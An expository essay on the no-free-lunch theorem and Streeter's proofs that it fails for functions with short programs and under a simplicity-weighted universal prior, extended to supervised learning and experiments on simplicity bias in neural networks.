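# Streeter's function classes that escape the no-free-lunch theorem

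## What the no-free-lunch theorem says and when it is true

The no-free-lunch theorem in search and optimization states that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. David Wolpert and William Macready circulated a first version in 1995 and published the standard version in 1997. Their result unsettled a field whose members spent much of their time inventing algorithms meant to beat older ones. In *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, Whitley and Watson report that many researchers dismissed the theorem because the set of all possible functions looks nothing like the problems people actually solve. Others took it as confirmation, Whitley and Watson write, that no effective general-purpose search method exists and that each application needs its own algorithm.

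The no-free-lunch theorem says that all search algorithms perform equally well on average, but whether this is true depends on which functions one averages over. In *Two Broad Classes of Functions…* (2003), Streeter proved that it fails for functions with short programs and for functions weighted by simplicity. His proofs combine a sharper version of the 1997 theorem with a measure of how simple a function is.

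### Black-box search

Let the search space X be a finite set of points, and let Y be a finite set of values. An unknown function f assigns a value in Y to each point in X. The points might be designs for an aircraft wing, and the value of each design its drag. An engineer who wants low drag can learn about f only by evaluating designs, for instance by running simulations. Researchers call this black-box search.

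A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next unvisited point to evaluate, given the points and values seen so far. Its performance vector is the list of values it obtains, in the order it obtains them. For example, suppose 0101 is the function on four points whose values at points 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 0 and 1. An algorithm that visits the points in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gets the performance vector 0, 1, 0, 1, while one that visits them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 gets 0, 0, 1, 1.

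A performance measure turns the performance vector into a number, such as the lowest value among the first hundred evaluations or the number of evaluations needed to find a 1. The theorem compares algorithms only by their distinct evaluations, so it ignores running time and repeat visits, though many real algorithms return to points they have already tried. The framework covers simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, but not branch and bound, which relies on the values of partial solutions.

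Each function f in the set has a probability P(f). The average performance of an algorithm A under a performance measure M is the sum of P(f) × M(V(A, f)) over all functions in the set, where V(A, f) is the performance vector of A on f. A no-free-lunch result holds for a set and its probabilities when, for every performance measure, all search algorithms have the same average performance. Otherwise there is a free lunch, which means that some algorithm beats another on average on at least one measure.

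### The 1997 theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved that a no-free-lunch result holds for the set of all functions from X to Y when every function is equally probable. Even when the goal is to find a maximum, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values does no better, averaged over all these functions, than one that descends, and neither beats picking points at random.

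The theorem holds for the full set of functions because the values at different points are independent. Drawing a function at random from this set is like rolling a fair die separately for each point, with one face for each value in Y. The values already seen therefore give no information about the others, and whichever new point an algorithm chooses next, every value in Y is equally likely there.

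Wolpert and Macready's proof uses induction on the number of evaluations. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. Whichever point an algorithm visits first, eight functions have a 0 there and eight have a 1. Each group of eight then splits into four and four at the second point, even if the algorithm chooses that point based on the first value. After four evaluations, each of the 16 possible performance vectors has come from exactly one function. Every algorithm therefore produces the same 16 vectors across the 16 functions, and algorithms differ only in which function produces which vector. A performance measure depends only on the vector, so its average over all 16 functions is the same for every algorithm. The argument also covers algorithms that make random choices.

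The theorem is about averages, so one algorithm may still beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready call it certain that a practitioner's problems do not come from a uniform distribution. Their practical point was that although most problems have some structure, its existence alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm.

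Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new cases, has its own no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible yes/no labellings, every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) traces this result to Wolpert's papers of the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the proof, which counts the labellings that agree with the examples. Exactly half of them give "yes" for any particular unseen case.

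### Closure under permutation

The equality also holds for some smaller sets of functions. In *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001), Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that when all functions in a set are equally probable, a no-free-lunch result holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if it contains every rearrangement of each member's values over the search space.

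The six functions on four points that have two 1s and two 0s form a closed set, since any rearrangement of two 1s and two 0s is already among them. Here is the number of evaluations that two visiting orders need to find a 1:

| Function | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2 |
| 0101 | 2 | 3 |
| 0011 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5/3 | 5/3 |

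Every other algorithm also averages 5/3, including those that adapt to what they find. Igel and Toussaint note in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004) that the average is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) when n of the |X| points have the wanted value.

The values are no longer independent, but the tie remains. After a 0 at the first point, the chance of a 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3 at each of the other three points, because two of them must be 1s. The values seen can therefore carry information about the values unseen without breaking the tie, as long as they never favour one unvisited point over another.

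The smaller set containing only 0101 and 1010 is not closed under permutation, because swapping the second and third values of 0101 gives 0011, which is missing. Visiting the first point and then the second finds a 1 after one evaluation on 1010 and two on 0101, an average of 1.5. Visiting the first, third and second points in that order takes one evaluation on 1010 and three on 0101, an average of 2. The second order is slower because a 0 at the first point already shows that the function is 0101, whose third value is also 0.

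The order that did worse on the pair does better on the other four functions. It needs six evaluations there in total, while the other order needs seven, and this offsets the one extra evaluation it needed on the pair. Any advantage on part of a closed set comes with an equal total disadvantage on the rest.

The six functions that arrange two 1s and two 0s show why closure is enough. An algorithm that makes no random choices cannot get the same performance vector from two different functions, because it would have to visit the same points in the same order and find the same values, which would make the functions identical. The six functions therefore give six different vectors. Only six arrangements of the values exist, so every such algorithm produces each one exactly once. A larger closed set combines several families like this one, each containing all the rearrangements of one list of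 values, so the same argument applies to each family.

Conversely, if a set of functions is not closed under rearrangement, some algorithm beats another on some performance measure. Suppose the set contains a function f but lacks some rearrangement g of it. Let algorithm A visit the points in a fixed order, and let algorithm B visit them in the order that would give the same vector of values on g that A gets on f. Now award 1 for that vector and 0 for every other. A scores 1 on f, while B could score 1 only on g, which is not in the set, so their averages differ. This measure is contrived, and the theorem does not guarantee a difference on any measure of practical interest.

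A no-free-lunch result can hold even when some functions are more probable than others. Igel and Toussaint, and independently Streeter, proved that it holds if and only if functions that are rearrangements of one another have the same probability. For example, the six functions with two 1s may be more probable than the four with a single 1, as long as the six share one probability and the four share another.

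*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) tested all 24 fixed visiting orders on all 16 functions from four points to 0 and 1, and the results were consistent with the theorem. When Sroka replaced the functions with their sums and differences, the orders had a stable ranking, which also fits the theory.

### How rare closed sets are

In *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, Igel and Toussaint (2003) counted the closed sets. A closed set that contains a function must contain the whole family of its rearrangements, so choosing a closed set means choosing which families to include. Functions on four points with the values 0 and 1 form five families, one for each possible number of 1s. That gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets out of 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of functions, about one in 2,100.

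In general, the number of families is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|), which grows far more slowly than the number of functions. With eight points (all the three-bit strings) and two values, the closed sets make up a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁴ of all sets of functions.

The count gives every set of functions the same weight, but nobody gets their problems by drawing a set at random, so it does not show that the theorem almost never applies. Whitley and Watson object that any particular collection of problems is vanishingly rare by this reckoning, including whatever applications one might want to study. We therefore cannot determine from the count whether the sets that engineers care about are closed.

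Igel and Toussaint noticed this gap and gave a second, stronger argument. In most applications, some points are neighbours and others are not. For example, two wing designs may be neighbours if they differ in a single parameter. If no function in the application has its highest and lowest values at neighbouring points, the set of functions is not closed, because some rearrangement of a function's values would put those two side by side. The set is also not closed if every function has fewer local minima (points with a lower value than all their neighbours) than some rearrangement of its values would have.

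Restrictions of this kind are plausible for many real problems. They imply that some algorithm performs better than others on some measure, but not which algorithm or by how much. Igel and Toussaint speak of the possibility of a "free appetizer".

### Description length

Steepness and local minima depend on which points count as neighbours. Streeter restricted functions in another way, by their description length. A function's description length, which many authors call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The program must output f(x) for every point x in X and an error code for any other input.

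If the search space is all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits and the values are 0 and 1, any function can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits, one for each string. The function that is 1 when a string contains an even number of 1s is highly compressible because one line of code can replace its table. A function whose values are chosen by tossing a coin for each string is almost certainly incompressible, meaning that no program for it is much shorter than its table. Fewer than one function in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than its table, because there are too few programs that short.

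Changing the programming language changes the description length of any function by at most a fixed number of bits. For example, a Python program becomes a C program if one attaches a Python interpreter written in C, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the function. This constant is much larger than the four-bit table of a function on four points, but it hardly matters for a function on a large search space.

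The no-free-lunch theorem can hold even for a set of functions that all have short programs. A needle function is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. On 20-bit strings, a program for one needs little more than the 20 bits that give the needle's position. Rearranging a needle function's values always gives a needle function, so the set of all 1,048,576 of them is closed under permutation. If they are equally probable, every search algorithm needs about 524,000 evaluations on average to find the needle.

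## Streeter's two classes: functions with short programs and functions weighted by simplicity

The needle functions are a hand-picked set. Streeter studied the set of all functions with short programs, which includes the needle functions, and the case where simple functions are weighted more heavily than complex ones. He proved that in both cases, some search algorithms perform better on average than others. He began with the conditions under which all search algorithms perform equally well.

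### When the values seen give no clue where to look

Streeter proved that a no-free-lunch result holds if and only if, whatever a search algorithm has seen so far, all unvisited points have the same probability distribution over values. Under this condition, the algorithm may learn a lot about which values remain but nothing about where they are. The six functions with two 1s and two 0s meet the condition, but the pair 0101 and 1010 does not.

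The condition is sufficient because no choice the algorithm makes can affect the probability of the next value. This holds at every evaluation, so every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given performance vector. The condition is also necessary. Suppose that after certain observations one unvisited point is more likely than another to have the value y. Two algorithms could visit the same points until they have made those observations, and then one could visit the likelier point and the other the less likely one. They make those observations equally often, but the first algorithm then gets y more often, so some performance vector is more probable for one of them than for the other. A measure that assigns 1 to that vector and 0 to all others therefore has a different expected value for each algorithm.

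Streeter's illustrations come from genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm represents each candidate solution as a string of "genes" and makes new candidates by mutating and recombining the strings with the best values. A string's value is called its fitness. If a no-free-lunch result held, the expected difference in fitness would be the same for every pair of strings. Two strings that shared 98% of their genes would differ in fitness as much, on average, as two that shared 2%. Mutating a single gene would change the fitness as much, on average, as replacing the whole string with a random one.

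Streeter's derivation of this has a small gap. He argues from the fact that all points have the same average fitness, which is not enough. Suppose one coin toss sets the first two of three points to the same value, 0 or 1, and a separate toss sets the third. All three average 1/2, but the first two never differ, while the first and third differ half the time. Streeter's conclusion is still correct, because the full no-free-lunch condition is stronger than equal averages. English identifies that condition as exchangeability in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (1996), meaning that shuffling the values among the points leaves every probability unchanged. Every pair of points therefore has the same joint distribution, and so the same expected difference.

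Another of Streeter's examples uses strings of 32 bits. Someone samples 1,000 strings that begin with one 16-bit pattern and finds an average fitness of 0.7, then samples 1,000 that begin with a different 16-bit pattern and finds an average of 0.3. Most people would expect a new string from the first group to do better than a new string from the second. Under a no-free-lunch result, each is equally likely to do better, and the gap between the two averages is an extreme coincidence.

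Because his condition is exact, Streeter could argue that anybody who applies the theorem has to assume these odd consequences, and that a researcher who rejects them has grounds for ignoring the theorem. McDermott (2019) takes up the point in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*. A set of functions is not closed under permutation if, for every function in the set, neighbouring points have more similar values, on average, than points picked at random. McDermott argues that this similarity between neighbours also justifies an algorithm that looks for new candidates near old ones.

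All this depends on a notion of similarity between points and on the belief that it matches the problem, but a class of functions can be defined by description length without either.

### Functions with short programs

A genetic algorithm might work on strings of 500 bytes and receive fitness values of 4 bytes. An explicit table of the fitness function would list 32 bits for each of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings, for a total of 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, which is more than any computer could hold. Researchers instead run compiled code that takes up perhaps tens of megabytes, which is smaller than the table by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Streeter concluded that real fitness functions are highly compressible, and he defined his first class by this property. It contains all functions with a description length of k bits or fewer, each equally probable.

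Streeter proves in his "Hashing theorem" that a no-free-lunch result does not hold for this class over a very wide range of k. He does this by counting programs and then rearrangements.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs have k bits or fewer. Each program computes at most one function, so the class has at most that many members. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the class has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions.

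Let h be a simple function in the class, and let G(h) be the number of distinct rearrangements of its values. For example, if the search space is the integers from 0 to 65,535 (all the 16-bit strings), h could be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. This function has a very short program, but its values are 32,768 1s and 32,768 0s, so G(h) is about 2⁶⁵⁵²⁸.

The class has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions, so it must lack nearly all of these rearrangements. Since it contains h but not all of h's rearrangements, it is not closed under permutation, and there is a free lunch. The same argument works whenever h has a program of k bits or fewer and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 is less than G(h). Streeter writes the second requirement as k < log₂(G(h) + 1) − 1.

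The theorem is named after hashing functions, which programmers use to scatter items across a table. These functions have short programs but produce many different values, which makes G(h) large. The proof works for any h, but a poor choice of h gives a weak bound. A needle function on the same search space has only 65,536 rearrangements, so using it would prove the result only for limits up to 15 bits. The class can hold all the needle functions, but the odd-even function has far too many rearrangements to fit.

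k also has a lower limit, because h has to be in the class. If k is so small that only constant functions have programs that short, the class is closed under permutation, since rearranging the values of a constant function changes nothing. Every algorithm then gets the same values in the same order. Streeter expects the lower limit to be tens of bytes on any reasonable machine.

For the upper limit, he let h be the remainder when x is divided by the number of possible values, and calculated G(h) for three cases:

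| Length of each string | Length of each value | Upper limit on k, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 bit | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| 32 bytes | 1 byte | 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 500 bytes | 4 bytes | 4.22 × 10¹²⁰⁵ |

For 16-bit strings, h is the odd-even function. The logarithm of G(h) is about 65,528, and subtracting 1 gives an upper limit of about 65,527 bits. A full table of the function's values takes 65,536 bits, only nine more. For 32-byte strings, the limit is about 32,000 bits below the full table's 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ bits, a negligible difference. Streeter compares 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

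Once k is large enough for a full lookup table plus the few instructions needed to read it, the class contains every function, and the 1997 theorem applies again. The Hashing theorem covers nearly every limit on k between the length of a trivial program and that of a lookup table. If a fitness function has to fit on a computer, the resulting limit is well inside this range.

I would not read too much into the class itself, because most of its functions have programs close to the length limit, k. This is because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit. If k is a hundred million bits, a typical member is about as complex as a sequence of a hundred million coin tosses and has little in common with a fitness function that somebody wrote for a purpose. Streeter's second class gives more weight to functions with short programs.

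### Functions weighted by simplicity

The universal prior assigns each function the probability that a program written by coin tosses would compute it. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can tell where each ends. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The universal prior of a function f adds up these probabilities over all programs that compute f:

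P(f) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that compute f

A function whose shortest program has 100 bits gets a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of all functions sum to at most 1, because no sequence of coin tosses can begin with two different self-delimiting programs.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, justify this weighting by arguing that if some unknown program generates the function, it is more natural to treat programs evenhandedly than functions. Treating all functions as equally probable puts nearly all the weight on functions with no pattern. The universal prior favours patterns without favouring any particular kind, so many people regard it as a formal version of Occam's razor. Streeter says the prior also gives high probability to problems that researchers have studied with genetic algorithms,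 such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

The universal prior is called "universal" because, for any other probability distribution that a computer can calculate, it gives every function at least a fixed fraction of the function's probability under that distribution. The fraction is the same for every function, but it can be very small, and it depends on the programming language.

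Streeter showed that there is a free lunch under the universal prior by using the condition for no free lunch when functions have unequal probabilities. This condition requires every function to have the same probability as each of its rearrangements, with functions outside the set given probability zero. The proof follows the one for closed sets. If a function f and its rearrangement g have different probabilities, then under a measure that counts only a single performance vector, one algorithm averages P(f) and another averages P(g).

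Igel and Toussaint proved the same condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, a preprint from March 2003, the year Streeter's paper appeared. English had argued for it in 1996, though in later notes he called his argument poor.

Under the universal prior, a function h whose shortest program has K bits has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. If a no-free-lunch result held for this prior, all G(h) rearrangements of h would have the same probability as h, so their total probability would be at least G(h) × 2⁻ᴷ. This total would exceed 1, which is impossible, if G(h) were greater than 2ᴷ. There is therefore a free lunch whenever K < log₂ G(h).

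The odd-even function on 16-bit strings easily meets this requirement. Even if its shortest program had 1,000 bits, the probabilities of 2⁶⁵⁵²⁸ rearrangements, at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ each, would add up to 2⁶⁴⁵²⁸.

Streeter notes that a similar proof works for any distribution in which probability strictly decreases as description length grows. Rearrangements with equal probabilities would then need equal description lengths, but there are too few K-bit programs to describe them all.

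Everitt and colleagues call Streeter's conditions "highly technical" and offer a version that depends only on the size of the search space. Their proof uses needle functions. If the machine receives the search space as an input, a program that puts the needle at the first point stays the same length however large the space is. But at least half of the needle functions need programs longer than log₂|X| − 1 bits, because there are too few shorter programs. In a large enough search space, some needle functions are therefore less probable than the one with its needle at the first point. A set of functions that gives a perfect tie when all are equally probable thus gives a free lunch under the universal prior.

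The needle argument's condition is easier to state than Streeter's, but it requires a much larger search space. Suppose that the odd-even function and the needle at the first point each need a program of 100 bits. Streeter's condition then holds once the search space has just over 100 points, while the needle argument needs more than 2¹⁰¹ points.

### Infinitely many functions

The 1997 no-free-lunch theorem fixes one finite search space and one finite set of values, so the "all possible functions" it is often said to cover are only the functions from that space to those values. If search spaces can be of any finite size, there are infinitely many functions, and they cannot all be equally probable. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise.

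People usually defend equal probabilities by saying that they make no assumptions. That defence doesn't work for infinitely many functions, where any choice of probabilities favours some functions over others.

Streeter's condition on rearrangements still applies, as long as performance measures have an upper bound so that the averages exist. The condition requires that a function's probability depend only on its search space and its list of values, not on how those values are arranged. A no-free-lunch result can hold, for example, if one chooses a search space of n points with probability 2⁻ⁿ and then tosses a coin for the value at each point. Streeter asks what reason there could be to think that the real world's probabilities meet this condition.

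Streeter addresses the possible objection that computer memory is finite, so the search space and the values are finite in practice too. He argues that finite memory also limits description length, so the Hashing theorem applies.

### How weak the guarantee is

Streeter acknowledges that a free lunch guarantees little. He did not show that any algorithm outperforms random or exhaustive search, or that the algorithms differ on a performance measure people normally use.

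The 16-bit example shows how far the proof is from practice. Suppose the measure gives 1 for the exact sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on through all 65,536 values, and 0 for anything else. An algorithm that visits the points in numerical order scores 1 on the odd-even function. It beats random search on this measure because most other visiting orders would score 1 only on a rearranged version of the function that the class does not contain. But producing that sequence has no practical use, and visiting the points in numerical order is just a form of exhaustive search. The advantage is also tiny, because the algorithm's average score is one divided by the number of functions in the class. For a limit of 1,000 bits, that score could be as little as 5 × 10⁻³⁰².

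On more useful measures, algorithms may still tie. For example, suppose three equally probable functions on three points have the values 012, 120 and 201. The set is not closed under permutation, since 021 is missing, but the first value observed averages 1 wherever the algorithm starts, and every fixed visiting order takes two evaluations on average to find the 2. Only an adaptive algorithm does better. It can identify the function from the first value and go straight to the 2, for an average of 5/3 evaluations. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a free lunch on a particular measure may require an adaptive algorithm, although showing that there is a free lunch on at least one measure never does.

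McDermott doubts that short programs are enough in practice. On some functions, searching near the best points found so far works well. Swapping the highest and lowest values of such a function gives a new one on which searching near the worst points works well instead, and the new function needs only a slightly longer program. The two functions together are not closed under permutation, so some algorithms perform differently on some measure. Even so, McDermott expects searching near the best points and searching near the worst to do equally well across the pair.

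Everitt and colleagues later proved that algorithms differ on a measure of practical interest, the average number of evaluations they need to find a function's maximum. This result holds under the universal prior if the search space is large enough.

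## How much a preference for simplicity gains in search and in learning

Engineers care how many evaluations an algorithm needs to find the maximum, so a free lunch on this measure could be useful. But the proof by Everitt and colleagues that one exists gives little reason to expect a large one. Suppose a search algorithm has evaluated every point except the first and a handful of others whose positions have no short description, and has found only zeros. A function that is zero everywhere except at the first point has a short program, while a function with its maximum at one of the other unevaluated points needs a long one. Under the universal prior, the first point is therefore the best one to evaluate next. An algorithm that does so beats an otherwise identical one that leaves the first point until last, but it saves only a handful of evaluations out of perhaps billions. Larger differences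 between algorithms may exist, since Everitt and colleagues only had to show that there is some difference.

### Needle functions set a floor

Everitt and colleagues also proved that under the universal prior, every algorithm's average number of evaluations grows in proportion to the size of the search space. This is because needle functions are simple but hard to search.

A needle function's program needs about log₂|X| bits for the needle's position, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest. Suppose the fixed part takes 20 bits and the search space is all strings of 100 bits. Each needle function then has a program of 120 bits and a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ needle functions, so their total probability is at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. This total stays the same for larger search spaces, because doubling the number of points halves the probability of each needle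 function but doubles how many there are.

If all needle functions are equally probable, every search algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find the needle, or about 2⁹⁹ for 100-bit strings. Even if an algorithm found the maximum of every other function on its first evaluation, the needle functions would raise its overall average to at least 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁹⁹ = 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³ evaluations. Each extra bit doubles this figure.

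The needle argument covers even uncomputable algorithms, including the one with the best average under the universal prior. For computable algorithms, Everitt and colleagues give a more general argument. A short program can try such an algorithm on every function and output one whose maximum the algorithm finds only at the last point. This program consists of the algorithm plus some fixed instructions, so its length does not depend on the size of the search space. The algorithm's worst case therefore has at least a fixed probability, and its average is at least that probability times |X|.

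The fraction may be tiny, on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an algorithm with a 100-bit program, and Everitt and colleagues describe the linear growth as mainly of theoretical importance. The needle bound can also be trivial. On 20-bit strings, the same calculation gives a minimum of half an evaluation. The bounds still allow one algorithm to be many orders of magnitude faster than another. They only rule out an average number of evaluations that grows more slowly than the search space, for example in proportion to its square root.

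The average also gives heavy weight to rare, very slow searches. In the 100-bit example, an algorithm could find the maximum at once in all but one case in a million and still average 6 × 10²³ evaluations. Someone who never meets a needle function would not encounter these slow searches. Everitt and colleagues conclude that description length alone does not determine how hard a function is to search, and they leave open what does.

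### When practitioners can ignore the theorem

McDermott thinks researchers can usually ignore the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem matters to someone who makes a claim about all functions on a search space, or about a closed set of them, and McDermott knows of no real application whose problems form such a set. His argument does not rely on description length.

One of Streeter's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In his version with six cities, the shortest tour has length 6 and the longest has length 32. Swapping two neighbouring cities in the shortest tour gives six other tours, each of length 8. Exchanging the values of the shortest and longest tours gives the originally shortest tour a length of 32, while its six neighbours still have a total length of 48. No set of distances could produce these values, because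 each leg of that tour also belongs to four of the six neighbouring tours, so these legs alone would contribute 4 × 32 = 128 to the neighbours' total. The rearranged function is therefore not a travelling salesman problem, so the set of such problems is not closed under permutation.

McDermott argues that the theorem allows one algorithm to beat random search on vehicle routing, planning and engineering design alike, although many researchers take it to mean that each application needs its own algorithm. Such an algorithm could do worse than random search only on functions that nobody wants to optimise. He argues that standard algorithms are already specialised in this broad sense, because researchers kept the ones that worked and dropped the rest.

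Wolpert and Macready said that somebody must know the structure of a problem and build it into the algorithm. McDermott disagrees, because an algorithm's performance does not depend on what its user knows. This explains how an algorithm can work without anyone understanding why, but it does not give a user reason to expect the algorithm to work on the next problem. McDermott accepts that such an expectation needs separate evidence, and he doubts that any single algorithm is best on all real problems.

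### Why simplicity helps more in prediction

A needle function is hard to search but easy to predict. A learner that guesses 0 for every point it has not seen makes at most one mistake, even if there are a million points. A search algorithm has to find the one point where the function is not 0, so predicting the others correctly is not enough. It also has to choose between points that would give it more information about the function and points that are likely to be the maximum.

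Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, studied learners that see the correct yes/no labels of some points and guess the rest. They proved that under a version of the universal prior, some learner beats the 50% average of the no-free-lunch theorem once there are enough points. Their learner guesses "yes" whenever all the labels it has seen are "yes". This works because the function that is "yes" everywhere is so simple that its probability stays above a fixed level however many points there are, while functions that make an exception for one of the few unseen points become less probable as the number of points grows. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", since it covers only a fixed number of unseen points and the gain may be tiny.

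Their main result is much stronger. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. If these labels come from a small random sample of a large and easily described set of points, the share of wrong guesses on the remaining points is at most roughly

2 × (description length of the function) ÷ (number of labelled points)

plus a contribution from constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits each. Take a function with a description length of 1,000 bits on ten million points, and let the learner see 100,000 labels. It then gets at most about 3% of the other labels wrong. For a labelling made by coin tosses, the description length is about ten million bits, and the bound exceeds 100%.

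The proof uses the learner's mistakes to compress a record of coin tosses. Suppose biased coin tosses decide which points the learner sees. The learner's function is right on those points, so it can differ from the true function only at points the learner did not see. If the two functions differed at many points, anyone who knew both could describe the coin tosses in fewer bits than random tosses require. Both functions have short descriptions, so there cannot be many mistakes.

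The sample has to be broad. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 four-bit strings, each correctly labeled by its first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, every label it sees is 0. It will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin flips determine which strings it sees, the learner will very likely find the right rule, at least in larger versions of the example, where the choice of programming language matters less.

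No computer can run this learner, because no program can find the description length of every function. Lattimore and Hutter suggest ordinary compression software as a substitute.

### Tests on neural networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for simplicity in real data and in neural networks. The models they tested are now several generations old.

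Goldblum and colleagues first used a standard program to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews. It reduced the reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they had shuffled the data at random. They then used trained networks to compress labels. A correct label takes one bit to record if the network gives it a probability of 1/2, and about 0.15 bits if the network gives it 0.9. They added the size of the compressed network and the necessary code, so that memorising the labels would not reduce the total. For most of their tables of data, and for two standard collections of small images, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels.

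In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the result. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for these tables, but the network still predicted well. A mathematical bound on its error rate, based on how far the trained network can be compressed, came close to its actual error rate. For example, if a network trained on a million examples compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new cases will be at most six percentage points above its error rate in training. They concluded that a preference for simple functions explains nearly all of the network's success on these tables.

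They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of text, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. They measured the complexity of a 100-bit sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random sequences averaged 98.36, those from untrained models about 98.00, and those from trained models between 46 and 61. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between random sequences and those from untrained models is certainly real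 but very small. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training.

One of their experiments measured directly what such a preference can gain. They combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT, and penalised the combination for relying on the larger one. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly:

| Model | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
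|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two of the three collections and fell three points short of it on the third, without anyone having to choose a network to suit the amount of data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* surveys later work. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Other groups have trained networks on the output of random programs so that the networks imitate prediction under the universal prior. In 2026, Cowsik and colleagues extended this method by letting the source of the programs evolve along with the network. It remains an open question whether networks favour short programs in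 general or only functions that narrower networks can compute.

### Simple in which language, and why expect it?

These experiments show that simplicity has worked so far. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland ask what "simple" means and why anyone should expect simplicity to keep working, a question the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg also asks. They start from a learner's need for an inductive bias, which makes it favour some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well.

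Their example is an unknown function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in equally many of them. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, and so f(0) = 0. But the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the observations equally well and gives f(0) = 9.

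Family size gives no reason to prefer f(x) = x to the rival function, because each belongs to a family of 361 functions, the straight lines of the form ax + b and the cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A learner that chooses from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, but that applies equally to both families. The straight lines predict well if the truth is a straight line and badly if it is the rival, while the reverse holds for the cubics. The cubic family looks contrived only to someone who already has an idea of what is simple.

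Description length alone does not determine how much a preference for simplicity gains, because the length depends on the language used. For any probability distribution over functions, one can design a language in which the more probable functions have shorter programs, so every inductive bias is a preference for simplicity in some language.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland prove that the past success of straight lines and short Python programs cannot be the ultimate justification for preferring simplicity. Suppose someone has fully solved many problems like the 19-point one and now faces another. If we treat each whole problem as a single observation, the original counting argument applies again. Each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions comes next in equally many of the sequences that begin with the problems already solved, so past success is evidence only if we already assume that future problems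 will resemble past ones.

Evolution does not escape the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland imagine a population of creatures in which each is born with one of the possible functions and dies if it gives a wrong answer. The creatures that survive tests on the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have all answered correctly three times, but if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will pass the next test.

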